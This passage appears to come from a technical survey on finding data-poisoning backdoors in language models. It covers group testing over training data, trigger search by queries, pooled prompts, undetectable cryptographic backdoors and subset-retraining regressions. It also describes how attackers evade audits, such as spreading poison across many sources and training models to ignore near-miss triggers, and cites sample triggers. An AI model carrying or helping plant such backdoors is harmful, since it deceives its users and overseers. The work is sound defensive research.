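The number of poisoned documents in each half falls in the range that Souly and colleagues did not test. If the threshold is 200 documents, both halves test negative and the search ends at the first split. If the threshold is 120, at least one half tests positive, because one must contain at least 125 of the 250 poisoned documents. The auditor then narrows the search to about 77 million documents, but all the quarters test negative and the search ends at the second split.

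Random halving generally works for about log2(k/u) rounds, where k is the number of poisoned documents and u is the number a pool must contain to test positive. Isolating one document among 155 million takes 28 rounds. Increasing the number of poisoned documents from 250 to 500 makes halving work for only one more round.

Another way to test a pool is to retrain the model without it and check whether the backdoor disappears. If the attacker planted k poisoned documents and the backdoor needs at least u of them, the removed pool must contain at least k − u + 1 for the test to turn positive. With 250 planted and a threshold of 125, that is 126 documents. This test is very sensitive if the attacker planted only just enough documents. With a threshold of 250, for example, removing any one of the 250 would disable the backdoor.

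### Splitting by source

Random splits fail because they spread the poisoned documents evenly between the halves. If all 250 came from one website or data supplier, an auditor who kept each source's documents together would put all of them in the same half. With a million sources, 20 rounds would be enough to identify the bad one, and reading all its documents would take little effort.

Training on half the corpus, then a quarter, then an eighth and so on would take about as much computing in total as one full run, or about $58,000 for the 13-billion-parameter model. But the last pools would be too small to train a language model, so the auditor would have to add trusted text to them. Keeping every run at full size would raise the total to about $1.2 million, still far below the $300 million for an ideal document-by-document search with full-size runs.

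The attacker can defeat this method by spreading the poison across more sources. If two websites supply 125 poisoned documents each, the first split that separates them puts both halves in the unknown range. If 250 websites supply one each, splitting by source is no better than splitting at random. Still, if a pool tests positive but both halves test negative, the auditor learns that the split may have divided the poison, and that grouping the documents differently, for example by topic or date, might keep it together.

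Splitting by source also changes which clean examples accompany the poison, which can hide a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They then fine-tuned the original model on 5,000 of these lists, none of which contained any German. The resulting model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 similar lists, written for other users by the model without the German instruction, it answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Without the clean lists, the model answered in German at most 4% of the time, even when trained on twenty times as many poisoned lists.

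They explain the effect with a simple regression model. In the poisoned lists, the task and the name Michael always occur together, so training can attribute the German habit to either one, and it favours the task. Clean lists without the name show that the task isn't responsible. The strength of the backdoor is then

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples and q, between 0 and 1, is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists attributing the habit to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists give L = 0.03 alone and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean ones, close to the measured 0% and 72%.

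A supplier's data could test negative when pooled by itself and still plant a backdoor in the full model. Adding trusted text to each pool helps only if the text resembles the suspect data. When general instruction data replaced the clean number lists, the model produced no German. Clarke and colleagues found a similar effect in a small image classifier, but they did not test pretraining or full fine-tuning of larger models. The effect also does not remove the threshold, since Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists even with 100,000 clean ones.

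Concentrating the poison can also make it easier to find. In the SilentCall experiments, 36 backdoors succeeded in datasets with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, and 31 of them activated on at most 2% of ordinary prompts. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 activated that rarely, and the model often uploaded credentials without the trigger. An auditor who trains a submodel on a single supplier's data might therefore see the behaviour without knowing the trigger. Since extra clean data can reveal one backdoor and hide another, it would make sense to test each supplier's data with and without added clean examples.

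### Threshold group testing

When the poison is spread over many sources, the auditor needs a method that works with insensitive tests. *Threshold Group Testing* (Damaschke, 2006) introduced the mathematical model for this problem. A test is positive if the pool contains at least u sought items and negative if it contains at most l. If the number is between l and u, the test can give either result. Ordinary group testing has l = 0 and u = 1. With any higher threshold, testing items one at a time reveals nothing, because each item tests negative on its own.

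The simplest case has a sharp threshold, with l = u − 1. In Damaschke's method, the searcher halves the set until both halves test negative, then divides the remaining items into u + 1 parts and tests every combination of u parts. Any u sought items occupy at most u parts, so at least one of these pools contains them all and tests positive. Each such round discards the one part left out of the positive pool, which is a third of the items when the threshold is 2 but less than 1% when it is 125. By Damaschke's formula, shrinking the corpus this way with a threshold of 125 could take about 300,000 tests.

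The auditor can search with far fewer tests by starting from a pool that is only just positive. To find one, the auditor puts the documents in a fixed order and uses bisection to find the shortest initial stretch that tests positive. This takes 28 tests, and it works because a longer stretch never contains fewer poisoned documents. The last document in the stretch must be poisoned, since the stretch would test negative without it. Removing that document leaves a reference pool with exactly u − 1 poisoned documents. If the auditor then adds a group of documents from the rest of the corpus, the pool tests positive exactly when the group contains at least one poisoned document. To search within the stretch, the auditor restores the last document and removes groups instead, and the pool tests negative exactly when a removed group contains a poisoned document.

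Each of these is an ordinary pooled test. Damaschke uses the same idea, adding u − 1 known positives to every pool. With Hwang's binary splitting, this method would find all 250 poisoned documents in at most about 5,450 tests, only 28 more than with an ideal test. But every pool would have to be large. With a threshold of 125, the reference pool alone is about half the corpus, so the tests would cost roughly $160 million in total, and cheap submodels trained on small pools would be useless.

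The more serious problem is that the threshold is probably not sharp. Damaschke calls g = u − l − 1 the gap, and proved that when g is above zero no method can guarantee an exact answer. Up to g clean items may end up in the answer and up to g sought items may be missing from it, because results inside the gap can be arbitrary and may fit a slightly wrong set as well as the right one. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, 100 documents always failed and 250 always worked, which gives l = 100, u = 250 and g = 149. Damaschke's guarantee of at most g errors of each kind requires at least u + g sought items, or 399 here. With only 250, the guarantee weakens to at most 249 errors of each kind, which would allow an answer that misses all but one of the poisoned documents.

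That is the worst case, in which an opponent chooses the results inside the gap. Real training runs vary by chance, and *Near-Optimal Stochastic Threshold Group Testing* (Chan, Cai and colleagues, 2013) analyses tests of this kind. Its method also relies on a reference pool near the threshold, to which the searcher adds groups of items many times. In one of the paper's models, the probability of a positive result rises linearly from the lower threshold to the upper one. One extra poisoned document then changes the probability by about 1/g, or 0.7 percentage points when the gap g is 149. The number of repetitions needed to detect such a small change grows with g², which is about 22,000 here. The SilentCall results varied from seed to seed, which suggests that this kind of noise is real, but no one has measured how steeply success rises between 100 and 250 documents.

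### When the threshold is close to the number of poisoned documents

For small thresholds, recent theory is encouraging. Coja-Oghlan, van der Hofstad and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithms for Threshold Group Testing*, studied a sharp threshold t with all pools fixed in advance. They let the number of items n grow, with k = n^θ sought items and t held constant. Their algorithm finds every sought item with high probability using slightly more than c·k·ln(n/k) tests, where c is the smallest value, over all choices of d, of the larger of

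c₁ = 1/H(P(X ≤ t − 1)) and c₂ = θ/(1 − θ) · 1/(−d·ln(1 − P(X = t − 1))).

Here d is the average number of sought items per pool, X is a Poisson random variable with mean d, and H is the entropy of a yes-or-no result with the given probability. The first term is smallest when positive and negative results are equally likely. The second term ensures that each sought item decides the result of some pools, which it does when a pool contains exactly t − 1 other sought items.

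With the corpus's values of n and k, the formula gives about 4,800 tests whether the threshold is 1, 2 or 10. When k grows faster than about n^0.41, a higher threshold can require fewer tests than ordinary group testing. Coja-Oghlan and colleagues match the known lower limit for one standard way of drawing random pools, but it is not known whether another design could do better. The algorithm also suits much larger problems than this one. It divides the items into about √(ln n) compartments, identifies the first few with extra tests and uses them to decode the rest. For 155 million documents, there would be five compartments, and the first three would need extra tests.

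These results don't carry over to a threshold of 125 or 200 when there are only 250 poisoned documents. They assume that the threshold, t, is negligible compared with the number of poisoned documents, k, so that an informative pool can be a small part of the corpus. A pool with even odds of a positive result contains about 4% of the corpus at a threshold of 10, half at 125, and about 80% at 200. Chan and colleagues likewise assume that the lower threshold is small compared with the number of sought items, but 100 is 40% of 250. For general thresholds, Coja-Oghlan and colleagues cite a bound on guaranteed recovery with fixed pools that grows as k(k − t)²·log(n/k). For k = 250 and t = 125, that expression is more than 50 million before multiplying by an unstated constant.

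Random pools do much better than that bound if a small chance of error is allowed. Suppose each pool is a random half of the corpus and the test turns positive once a pool contains 125 poisoned documents. A given poisoned document changes the result only if the pool contains exactly 124 of the other 249, which happens about 5% of the time. Including it therefore raises the chance of a positive result by about five percentage points, while including a clean document makes no difference. Separating the 250 poisoned documents from 155 million clean ones by this difference alone would take about 37,000 training runs, seven times the counting bound. If the chance of a positive result instead rose steadily between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, it would take more than a million runs.

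A more promising approach is to make the test more sensitive. *Group Testing with Selectable Thresholds* (Tran, McMorrow and Scarlett, 2026) lets the searcher choose a threshold for each test, as if the testing device had a sensitivity setting. The counting bound still applies, but the paper's methods approach it as the highest available threshold grows. They first find most of the sought items with ordinary tests, then find the rest with tests at higher thresholds. For submodels, the learning rate is a crude sensitivity setting, since raising it cut the number of poisoned examples GPT-3.5 Turbo needed from 90 to 20. But the first stage needs a threshold of 1, and none of the training experiments came close to that.

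Repeating documents might also help. Coja-Oghlan and colleagues point out that if a test counts every copy of an item, including each item t times turns a threshold test into an ordinary one. A submodel would train on every document in its pool 250 times, in the hope that 250 copies of one poisoned document work as well as 250 different ones. The evidence so far is discouraging. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as they used for the largest mixture, and the model still produced no German, although that run also lacked the clean lists that the backdoor needed. Repetition would also take a lot of computing. The largest pools in Hwang's method have about half a million documents, and training on each document 250 times would take almost as much as training on the whole corpus once.

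## How many queries it takes to find a trigger

Submodel tests need a symptom to check for, and a working trigger would provide one. Searching for a trigger requires only queries to the finished model. The number of queries needed depends on how many different triggers would work, how much each response reveals, and how many candidates fit into one query.

### Any trigger that works

An auditor only needs to find an input pattern that sets off the backdoor reliably enough, even if it isn't the exact pattern the attacker planted. *What Response Marginals Miss* (Hwang and Seok, 2026) calls this *functional recovery*. The paper studies image classifiers with a backdoor that makes the model give a particular wrong label, the target. The auditor knows the target label and has a list of candidate triggers. The search succeeds if it returns a candidate whose attack success rate is at least a chosen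 threshold τ, such as 90%.

Each query adds one candidate to one image and returns the model's label. The *query budget* of a search method is the number of queries it needs to return a working trigger with probability at least 1 − δ, whichever possible backdoored model it is given. The optimal budget is the smallest that any method can achieve. Computation between queries does not count toward the budget, and the method may return a candidate it never tried if the other responses indicate that it works.

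Many backdoors respond to more than the planted trigger. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that make two 7-billion-parameter language models comply with harmful requests, then tested shortened versions of the triggers. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, "BadMagic" worked on 35 of 50 requests, "BadMag" on 33 and "agic" on 26. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same three worked on 25, 19 and 6. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, a trigger that cited one RFC (a numbered internet standard) also worked with other RFC numbers, but not with an ISO standard cited in the same way.

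Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that alternative triggers are unavoidable if a trigger can survive small changes such as image compression. In their experiments on image classifiers, some defences cut the planted trigger's success to chance level, yet alternative triggers still worked more than 90% of the time. They used access to the model's internals to find these alternatives, so an auditor who can only query the model might not find them.

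An alternative trigger is less useful than the planted one for searching the data. The poisoned documents may not contain the alternative trigger, so a text search for it can miss them. It also might not work on a submodel trained on the same poison.

### Random search

The simplest method draws L candidates at random, tries each on r random inputs and returns one whose measured success rate reaches the threshold. Hwang and Seok prove that it fails with probability at most

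(1 − ρ)^L + 2L·e^(−2rη²).

Here ρ is the chance that a randomly drawn candidate works. The first term is the chance that none of the L candidates works, as in random checking of documents. The second term covers measurement errors, where a candidate happens to do much better or worse on r inputs than it would overall. It depends on η, the smallest gap between any candidate's true success rate and the threshold. Limiting each term to δ/2 gives

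L = ln(2/δ)/ρ and r = ln(4L/δ)/(2η²),

both rounded up, for a total of L × r queries.

Suppose one candidate trigger in a million works, meaning it succeeds on more than 50% of inputs, and every candidate's success rate is either below 10% or above 90%. For a 95% chance of finding a trigger, the auditor draws 3.7 million candidates and tries each on 61 inputs. That takes 225 million queries, which cost about $13,500 at $60 per million. If success rates can be as close as 10 percentage points to the 50% threshold, each candidate needs 976 inputs and the cost rises to about $216,000. An auditor could avoid most of these repeated tests by dropping candidates that fail on the first few inputs.

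The number of candidates is harder to reduce. Alternative triggers help by raising ρ. If a hundred times as many candidates work, the auditor needs to draw only a hundredth as many. But an attacker can lower ρ by training the model not to respond to near misses.

### Same success rates, different budgets

An adaptive search can do much better than random search if unsuccessful queries also carry information. Hwang and Seok constructed two families of backdoored classifiers, FAST and SLOW, to show that success rates don't determine how much better adaptive search does.

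The smallest size at which the families differ has H = 24 possible models and 24 candidate triggers. Each model has one working trigger, different from every other model's. The auditor knows how all 24 models would respond to every candidate but not which model is under test. Sixteen are "core" models, numbered 0 to 15, and eight are "auxiliary" models. Querying a core model's trigger reveals little, because it produces the target label on that model and the same non-target label on the other 23. The informative queries use the auxiliary models' triggers.

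In FAST, these queries reveal the core model's number in binary. The first returns label 1 if the last binary digit is 0 and label 2 if it is 1, and the next three do the same for the other digits. If the four responses are 2, 1, 2 and 2, the digits add up to 1 + 4 + 8 = 13, so the auditor returns the trigger for model 13 without having tried it. Auxiliary models return other labels at the first query, which distinguishes them from core models, and they also take at most four queries. No method can do better, because each query has at most two possible responses among the core models, so distinguishing all 16 takes four queries.

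In SLOW, each of these queries also gives label 1 for eight core models and label 2 for eight, but the split is different. The first query returns label 2 for models 1 to 8. The second separates models 1 and 8 from the other six, and each later query rules out only one of those six. The search can take seven queries, which Hwang and Seok prove is optimal.

Every candidate has the same attack success rate on corresponding models in the two families, FAST and SLOW, and every query returns each label for the same number of models. The first query is therefore equally informative in both. Later queries in FAST split the remaining models evenly, while those in SLOW mostly return information the auditor already has. The optimal budget is log2(2H/3) queries for FAST and H/3 − 1 for SLOW, so the gap grows without limit as H increases.

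The advantage disappears if the auditor learns only whether the model returned the target label. Each query then tests one candidate trigger, and a negative result rules out only one of the H possible models. In the worst case the auditor must rule out all but one, which takes H − 1 queries in both families. Accepting a 50% chance of failure only halves this number.

| Possible models (H) | FAST | SLOW | Either family, yes-or-no responses |
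|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |
| 1,572,864 | 20 | 524,287 | 1,572,863 |

Hwang and Seok trained 168 classifiers, one for each model in both families at H = 12, 24 and 48, to check that real networks can behave this way. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and the candidate triggers were black-and-white patterns in a corner of the image. All 6,048 responses matched the design, and each classifier had exactly one trigger above the 90% threshold, with a success rate of at least 99.97%. The first three rows of the table therefore apply exactly to these classifiers. But Hwang and Seok trained them to fit the design, and a real auditor would not have a complete list of possible models and their responses.

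The experiments also included a more realistic search, which adjusts a pattern one pixel at a time and favours changes predicted to raise the success rate. With 32,768 queries, it found a working trigger for an ordinary patch backdoor in 87% of trials using yes-or-no responses and 89% using full labels. It succeeded in about 8% of trials on a version trained to give correct answers when noise blurred the trigger, and never when training also included correct answers for triggers with one pixel missing. Full labels gave little advantage over yes-or-no responses in this search, which relied on near misses for guidance.

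### Pooled prompts

Finding a trigger with yes-or-no responses takes up to H − 1 queries because each query tests one candidate. A prompt to a language model can hold many candidates, so an auditor could put a large group of tokens into one prompt and check whether the model misbehaves. If it does, the auditor can keep halving the group to narrow down the trigger.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and one of them is the trigger. The auditor divides the vocabulary into 100 prompts of 1,000 tokens each. Finding the prompt that sets off the backdoor takes at most 100 queries, and bisecting that prompt to isolate the token takes 10 more, because 2^10 is just over 1,000. The total is about 110 queries at most, or about 60 on average, since the auditor can stop the first pass at the first positive result. If one prompt could hold half the vocabulary, bisection alone would take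 17 queries.

Pooling saves little money when the trigger is a single token, because testing 100,000 tokens in short, separate queries costs only about $6. It would matter most for longer triggers. There are 10 billion ordered pairs of tokens, and testing them one at a time would cost $600,000.

No published experiment appears to have used pooled prompts. The closest is *TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026), which searches the whole vocabulary for triggers in add-ons to image generators. However, it scores one token at a time from the model's weights instead of querying the model.

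### Whether a trigger works among a thousand other tokens

The scheme needs a trigger that works anywhere in the prompt and that the other tokens don't mask. The auditor must also be able to recognise the misbehaviour, which could be difficult if a prompt of random tokens makes even a clean model respond strangely.

The evidence on trigger position comes from short prompts. Li and colleagues placed three triggers at the start, middle and end of harmful requests and concluded that position hardly matters. Most of their results support this, but in Llama-2 the trigger "Discussing OpenAI" worked on 66% of requests at the start, 60% in the middle and 18% at the end. *BadTemplate* (2026) hid a backdoor in the instructions of a chat template, outside the model's weights, and found instead that the trigger worked best at the end and worst in the middle.

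If a trigger lands in a position where it works less often, an auditor could shuffle the tokens and try again. A trigger that works 18% of the time has about a 95% chance of working at least once in 15 independent attempts. Repeating the first pass 15 times would take 1,500 prompts, which is still a small number. Shuffling would not help if a thousand surrounding tokens suppressed the trigger in every arrangement.

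*A framework for generalized group testing with inhibitors* (2018) models masking with items called inhibitors, which interfere with finding the items being sought. A few inhibiting tokens would be manageable, because different shuffles would separate them from the trigger. If longer prompts weakened the trigger, the auditor would have to use shorter ones, and the number of queries would rise in proportion.

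Length can also cause misbehaviour. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used as few as 90 poisoned examples to plant backdoors that activate when the input reaches a certain length, whatever it contains. They also built backdoors that need both a particular length and a particular phrase. A long pooled prompt could set off a length-triggered backdoor, and both halves would test negative because they are shorter. To separate the effects of length and content, an auditor could keep every prompt the same length by replacing the removed candidates with tokens that earlier queries had cleared.

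An auditor can easily catch false alarms at the end of the search by testing the suspected trigger in ordinary prompts. A trigger that fails to activate in its pool is a bigger problem, because the auditor gets no sign that anything went wrong.

### When the order of the tokens matters

Many triggers are phrases, such as Khilar's four-token "Quartz ledger:". If the tokens must appear next to each other in the right order, a pool that contains all four in any other arrangement will test negative. A prompt of 1,000 tokens contains only 999 of the 10 billion possible adjacent pairs. Some sequences contain every ordered pair exactly once, and splitting one into prompts that overlap by one token would cover all the pairs in about 10 million prompts.

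A 1,000-token prompt can test about 1,000 phrases of any short length, but each extra token in the trigger multiplies the number of possible phrases by 100,000. Pooling makes it practical to search for two-token triggers, but not longer ones.

Some backdoors are less strict about order and spacing. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to misclassify text containing "James Bond". The trigger worked 87% of the time, compared with an error rate of about 20% without it. Reversing the two words weakened it considerably. The rate fell to 74% with one extra token between the words, 50% with two, and 44% with twenty. When the researchers trained the model on several similar triggers together, "James Bond" still worked 86% of the time with twenty tokens in between.

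"James" alone worked 43% of the time and "Bond" alone 41%, so an auditor could look for the words separately. Telling a 41% rate from a 20% rate takes about 50 queries if the auditor accepts a 5% chance of a false positive and a 5% chance of a false negative. Testing 100,000 words this way would take five million queries, cost about $300, and wrongly flag about 5,000 words, which the auditor would have to test further. An attacker could try to remove this clue with decoy phrases like Khilar's.

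Other ways of narrowing the vocabulary would help for the same reason. *Competition Report* (2024) describes a contest in which random search over 32,001 tokens was very inefficient until one team compared the models' weights and cut the list, in most cases to between 33 and 62 candidates. Fifty tokens form only 6.25 million four-token strings, and trying them all would cost about $375.

### Triggers that need several words in any order

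If the trigger works whenever all its words are in the prompt, regardless of their order or distance apart, group testing applies again. The relevant model is *complex group testing*, where a complex is a set of items that produces a positive result only when all of them are in the pool. *Concomitant Group Testing* (2023) defines a test as positive if the pool contains at least one complete complex. *Two Models of Nonadaptive Group Testing for Designing Screening Experiments* (2014) gives the example of chemical samples that are dangerous only in combination.

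One real backdoor comes close to this model. The developers of the language model Gaperon-8B deliberately planted a harmless trigger during pretraining, three Latin words that make it switch from English to French. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, tried the words in all six orders. The original order worked 98.9% of the time, four others worked at least 96% of the time, and the full reversal worked 70% of the time. All three words had to be present. The order of the three tokens within each word did matter, so an auditor would have to pool whole words instead of tokens. Kulumba and colleagues kept the three words together at the end of the prompt, where they may work better than they would among hundreds of other words.

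To find a two-word complex with pools of 1,000, the auditor can divide 100,000 words into 200 groups of 500 and test every pair of groups, which takes at most 19,900 prompts. At least one of these prompts must contain both words. The auditor then uses binary search to find the shortest opening stretch of that prompt that still sets off the backdoor, as with the reference pool in threshold group testing. The last word of that stretch is one of the trigger words. The auditor moves it to the front and repeats the search to find the other. The two searches together take another 20 or so prompts.

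The table compares the first pass of this search with the search for adjacent tokens in a fixed order. It assumes 100,000 tokens or one-token words, with 1,000 in each prompt, 100-token answers, and GPT-6 Luna's price.

| Trigger length | Prompts if order and spacing matter | Cost | Prompts if neither matters | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 cents | 100 | 2 cents |
| 2 | 10 million | $1,500 | 19,900 | $3 |
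| 3 | 1 trillion | $150 million | 4.5 million | $670 |
| 4 | 10^17 | $15 trillion | 1.05 billion | $160,000 |

Longer prompts help much more when order and spacing don't matter. With 10,000 words per prompt, finding a three-word complex takes 4,060 prompts, down from 4.5 million. If the trigger still worked in a single prompt containing all 100,000 words, bisection would find the three words in about 50 queries.

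The auditor can also fix all the pools in advance. For at most d complexes with at most s members each, *A Fast Hierarchical Splitting Approach for Non-Adaptive Learning of Random Hypergraphs* (2026) cites a design in which the number of tests grows in proportion to

(d + s)^(d+s+1) / (d^d · s^s) · log n.

For one three-word complex, this is about 38 log n times an unstated constant. To learn the most from each test, such a design would put about three-quarters of the vocabulary into every pool.

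*Concomitant Group Testing* describes a related model that fits alternative triggers, in which a pool tests positive if it contains at least one item from each of several sets. Sivapiromrat and colleagues found that "Jim Bond" and "James Bind" also set off their backdoor, though less often than the original trigger, so one set could hold "James" and "Jim", and the other "Bond" and "Bind". A search that uses this structure can take considerably fewer tests than methods for arbitrary complexes.

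### Backdoors that queries cannot find

Cryptography limits what any search of this kind can achieve. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed how to use a digital signature scheme to add a backdoor to any deep-learning model. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, but a program can check one without the key. The backdoored model changes its behaviour only when the input carries a valid signature.

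Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an auditor limited to queries cannot feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. The backdoor is also *non-replicable*, which means that seeing some activated inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. Pooling prompts would not help, because the auditor cannot feasibly put a valid signature into the pool. This limit depends on the auditor's computing power, whereas Hwang and Seok count queries and allow as much computation as necessary.

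Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that remain undetectable even to someone who can read the whole model, including its weights, but only for certain simple kinds of model. One of these backdoors relies on the assumed difficulty of a mathematical problem called continuous learning with errors. The attacker tampers with the random numbers used to set up the model and then trains it normally.

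Kalavasis and colleagues extended this result to neural networks trained by any method, provided that the developer obfuscates the finished network before releasing it. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. Their proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that a strong form of obfuscation, called indistinguishability obfuscation, is possible. Cryptographers have candidate constructions for both. The version for language models also needs a steganographic function, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

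These results rule out an efficient audit that detects every possible backdoor from queries alone, and in some settings even with full access to the weights. They don't show that ordinary backdoors are hard to find. The result for obfuscated networks assumes that honest developers obfuscate their models too, so it doesn't apply to a model released with ordinary weights. All of these constructions require the attacker to build or alter the model itself, and they give no way to plant such a backdoor by adding documents to someone else's training data. Cryptography also can't protect a trigger that is a single fixed token, because an auditor who recognises the misbehaviour can try every token in the vocabulary.

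## Experiments that retrain on random subsets of the data

An auditor who has a trigger, or one logged prompt that set off the backdoor, can use group testing to search the training data. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, came closest to doing this in practice. They poisoned several image and text datasets, trained hundreds or thousands of submodels on random subsets, and measured how strongly each submodel showed the planted behaviour. They used regression to pick out the few training items whose presence best explained the results. The search is non-adaptive, so all the training runs can start at the same time.

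Each search started from one test input that the poisoned model got wrong, such as a photo with the trigger pasted in. A submodel's result was the probability it gave to the attacker's label for that input. Because the subsets don't depend on the test input, an auditor could train the submodels before anything has gone wrong and reuse them for any misclassified input found later.

### The average marginal effect

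Retraining without a poisoned item usually barely changes the result, so the change is a poor measure of that item's responsibility. In one experiment, 50 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 were poisoned, and removing up to half of the training images at random made no difference to the backdoor. In another, with 20 poisoned images, Lin and colleagues trained 39 models that each lacked one image. Leaving out a poisoned image often had hardly more effect than leaving out a clean one, because the other 19 kept the backdoor working.

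An item makes a difference only in subsets small enough for the backdoor to be in doubt. Lin and colleagues therefore defined the *average marginal effect* (AME) of item i as

AME(i) = E[U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S)],

where U(S) is the result for a submodel trained on S, and the average runs over random subsets S that leave out item i. To draw a subset, they first picked an inclusion rate p at random, usually from 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and then included each item with probability p. They used several rates because an auditor doesn't know beforehand how much data it takes for the backdoor to appear.

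If p is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, the AME equals the *Shapley value*, a measure from game theory that divides credit among the members of a team. Computing Shapley values exactly would take a training run for every possible subset, so researchers estimate them. Lin and colleagues simulated a case with 1,000 items in which the result is 1 if at least two of three particular items are present, and 0 otherwise. Removing one of the three from the full set changes nothing, yet each has a Shapley value of one third. With small numbers of simulated runs, Lin and colleagues' estimates were closer to the true values than those from a 2019 method by Jia and colleagues that uses ideas from group testing.

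### Sparse regression

Every submodel provides evidence about every item, including those left out of its subset, so a regression can estimate all the effects from the same runs. For a submodel trained at inclusion rate p, Lin and colleagues gave each item the value 1/(√v·p) if the subset contained it and −1/(√v·(1 − p)) if not, where v is the average of 1/(p(1 − p)) over the rates used. These values average zero at every rate and are uncorrelated between items. The best linear prediction of the result then gives item i a coefficient of exactly AME(i)/√v, even if the items' effects aren't additive.

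With 50,000 images and only 12,500 submodels, an ordinary regression has infinitely many perfect solutions. The LASSO, a standard form of regression for such cases, chooses the coefficients β that minimise

Σₘ (yₘ − Σᵢ βᵢxₘᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ |βᵢ|,

where yₘ is the result for submodel m and xₘᵢ is the value of item i in that submodel. The second sum penalises large coefficients and sets most of them to exactly zero. A larger λ leaves fewer suspects.

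The method assumes sparsity, meaning that only k of the N items have a nonzero AME and k is much smaller than N. With M submodels, the total error in the coefficients is, with high probability, at most a constant times √(k log N / M). For a fixed error, the number of submodels needed grows only in proportion to k log N, much like the number of tests in ordinary group testing. Lin and colleagues extended the result to cases where the remaining items have small effects instead of none. Poisoning should fit the sparsity assumption well, because an attacker usually controls a small part of the data.

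### Dummy items that limit false accusations

The LASSO can still give a clean item a positive coefficient by chance. To guard against this, Lin and colleagues used a dummy variable, called a *knockoff*, for each item. They randomly decided whether each subset "included" the knockoff, at the same rate as for the real item. The knockoff has no effect on training, so any coefficient it receives is due to chance.

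They then calculated each item's lead over its dummy, counting negative coefficients as zero. A clean item should lead its dummy about as often as the dummy leads it, so the number of dummies that lead by a given margin is an estimate of how many clean items do. The auditor chooses q, the share of false accusations to tolerate, and sets the cutoff where the ratio of leading dummies to leading items falls to q. Lin and colleagues set q to zero in most experiments, so they flagged an item only if its lead was larger than any dummy's.

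In the experiment with 50 poisoned images, adding knockoffs to the regression raised precision from 88.3% to 96.9% and lowered recall from 60.9% to 54.4%. Even without knockoffs, the regression was much more precise than simply comparing the average result with and without each image, which gave a precision of 28.5% at the same recall.

### How many submodels the searches took

Lin and colleagues reported the size of each search as a constant c in the formula M = c·k·log2 N. The table converts these constants into numbers of submodels and adds the counting bound for comparison. An item is a single image in the CIFAR-10 experiments, but in the others it is a *source*, such as all the images from one user or web address. "Fine-tuned" means the researchers briefly fine-tuned the full poisoned model on each subset instead of training a new one.

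| Dataset and training method | Items | Poisoned items | Submodels | Precision | Recall | Counting bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 50,000 | 50 | 12,500 | 96.9% | 54.4% | 567 |
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuned | 50,000 | 50 | 18,700 | 97.5% | 87.1% | 567 |
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 49,970 | 20 | 2,500 | 95.3% | 58.8% | 252 |
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuned | 49,970 | 20 | 15,000 | 99.0% | 64.8% | 252 |
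| CIFAR-10 subset, last layer only | 4,960 | 10 | 980 | 96.1% | 100% | 101 |
| EMNIST handwriting, from scratch | 3,578 | 10 | 1,900 | 100% | 78.9% | 97 |
| ImageNet photos, fine-tuned | 5,025 | 5 | 740 | 100% | 78.0% | 55 |
| Amazon book reviews, fine-tuned | 1,000 | 11 | 2,600 | 99.0% | 97.3% | 85 |

The searches used roughly 10 to 60 times as many tests as the counting bound, and most missed a fifth or more of the poisoned items. They rarely flagged a clean item, but a recall of 54% would leave 23 of the 50 poisoned images in place. The experiments on inclusion rates below suggest that this could be enough to keep the backdoor working.

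Fine-tuning a submodel on CIFAR-10 took 7.9 seconds, compared with 108.5 seconds for training one from scratch. At those speeds, the 18,700 fine-tuning runs would take about 41 hours on one machine, and the 12,500 runs from scratch about 376 hours. But a fine-tuned submodel starts with the backdoor, which fine-tuning then has to remove, and this makes the results noisier. With 20 poisoned images and 2,500 submodels, recall was 0.8% with fine-tuning and 58.8% with training from scratch.

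The book-review search used more than two and a half submodels per source. Removing the 1,000 sources one at a time would have taken only 1,000 runs, but it would probably have found nothing. The 11 poisoned sources held 1,030 poisoned reviews, about 94 each. Removing one source would have left more than 900, probably plenty to keep the backdoor working, so all 1,000 runs would have given similar results. The random subsets were informative because they often removed most of the poisoned sources together.

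Lin and colleagues also planted three backdoors in one CIFAR-10 dataset, each with 20 poisoned images and its own trigger position. Given a symptom of one backdoor, the search found that backdoor's images with an average precision of 96% to 97% and recall of 66% to 90%. SCAn, an outlier detector, put nearly all the poisoned images in one group with many clean ones.

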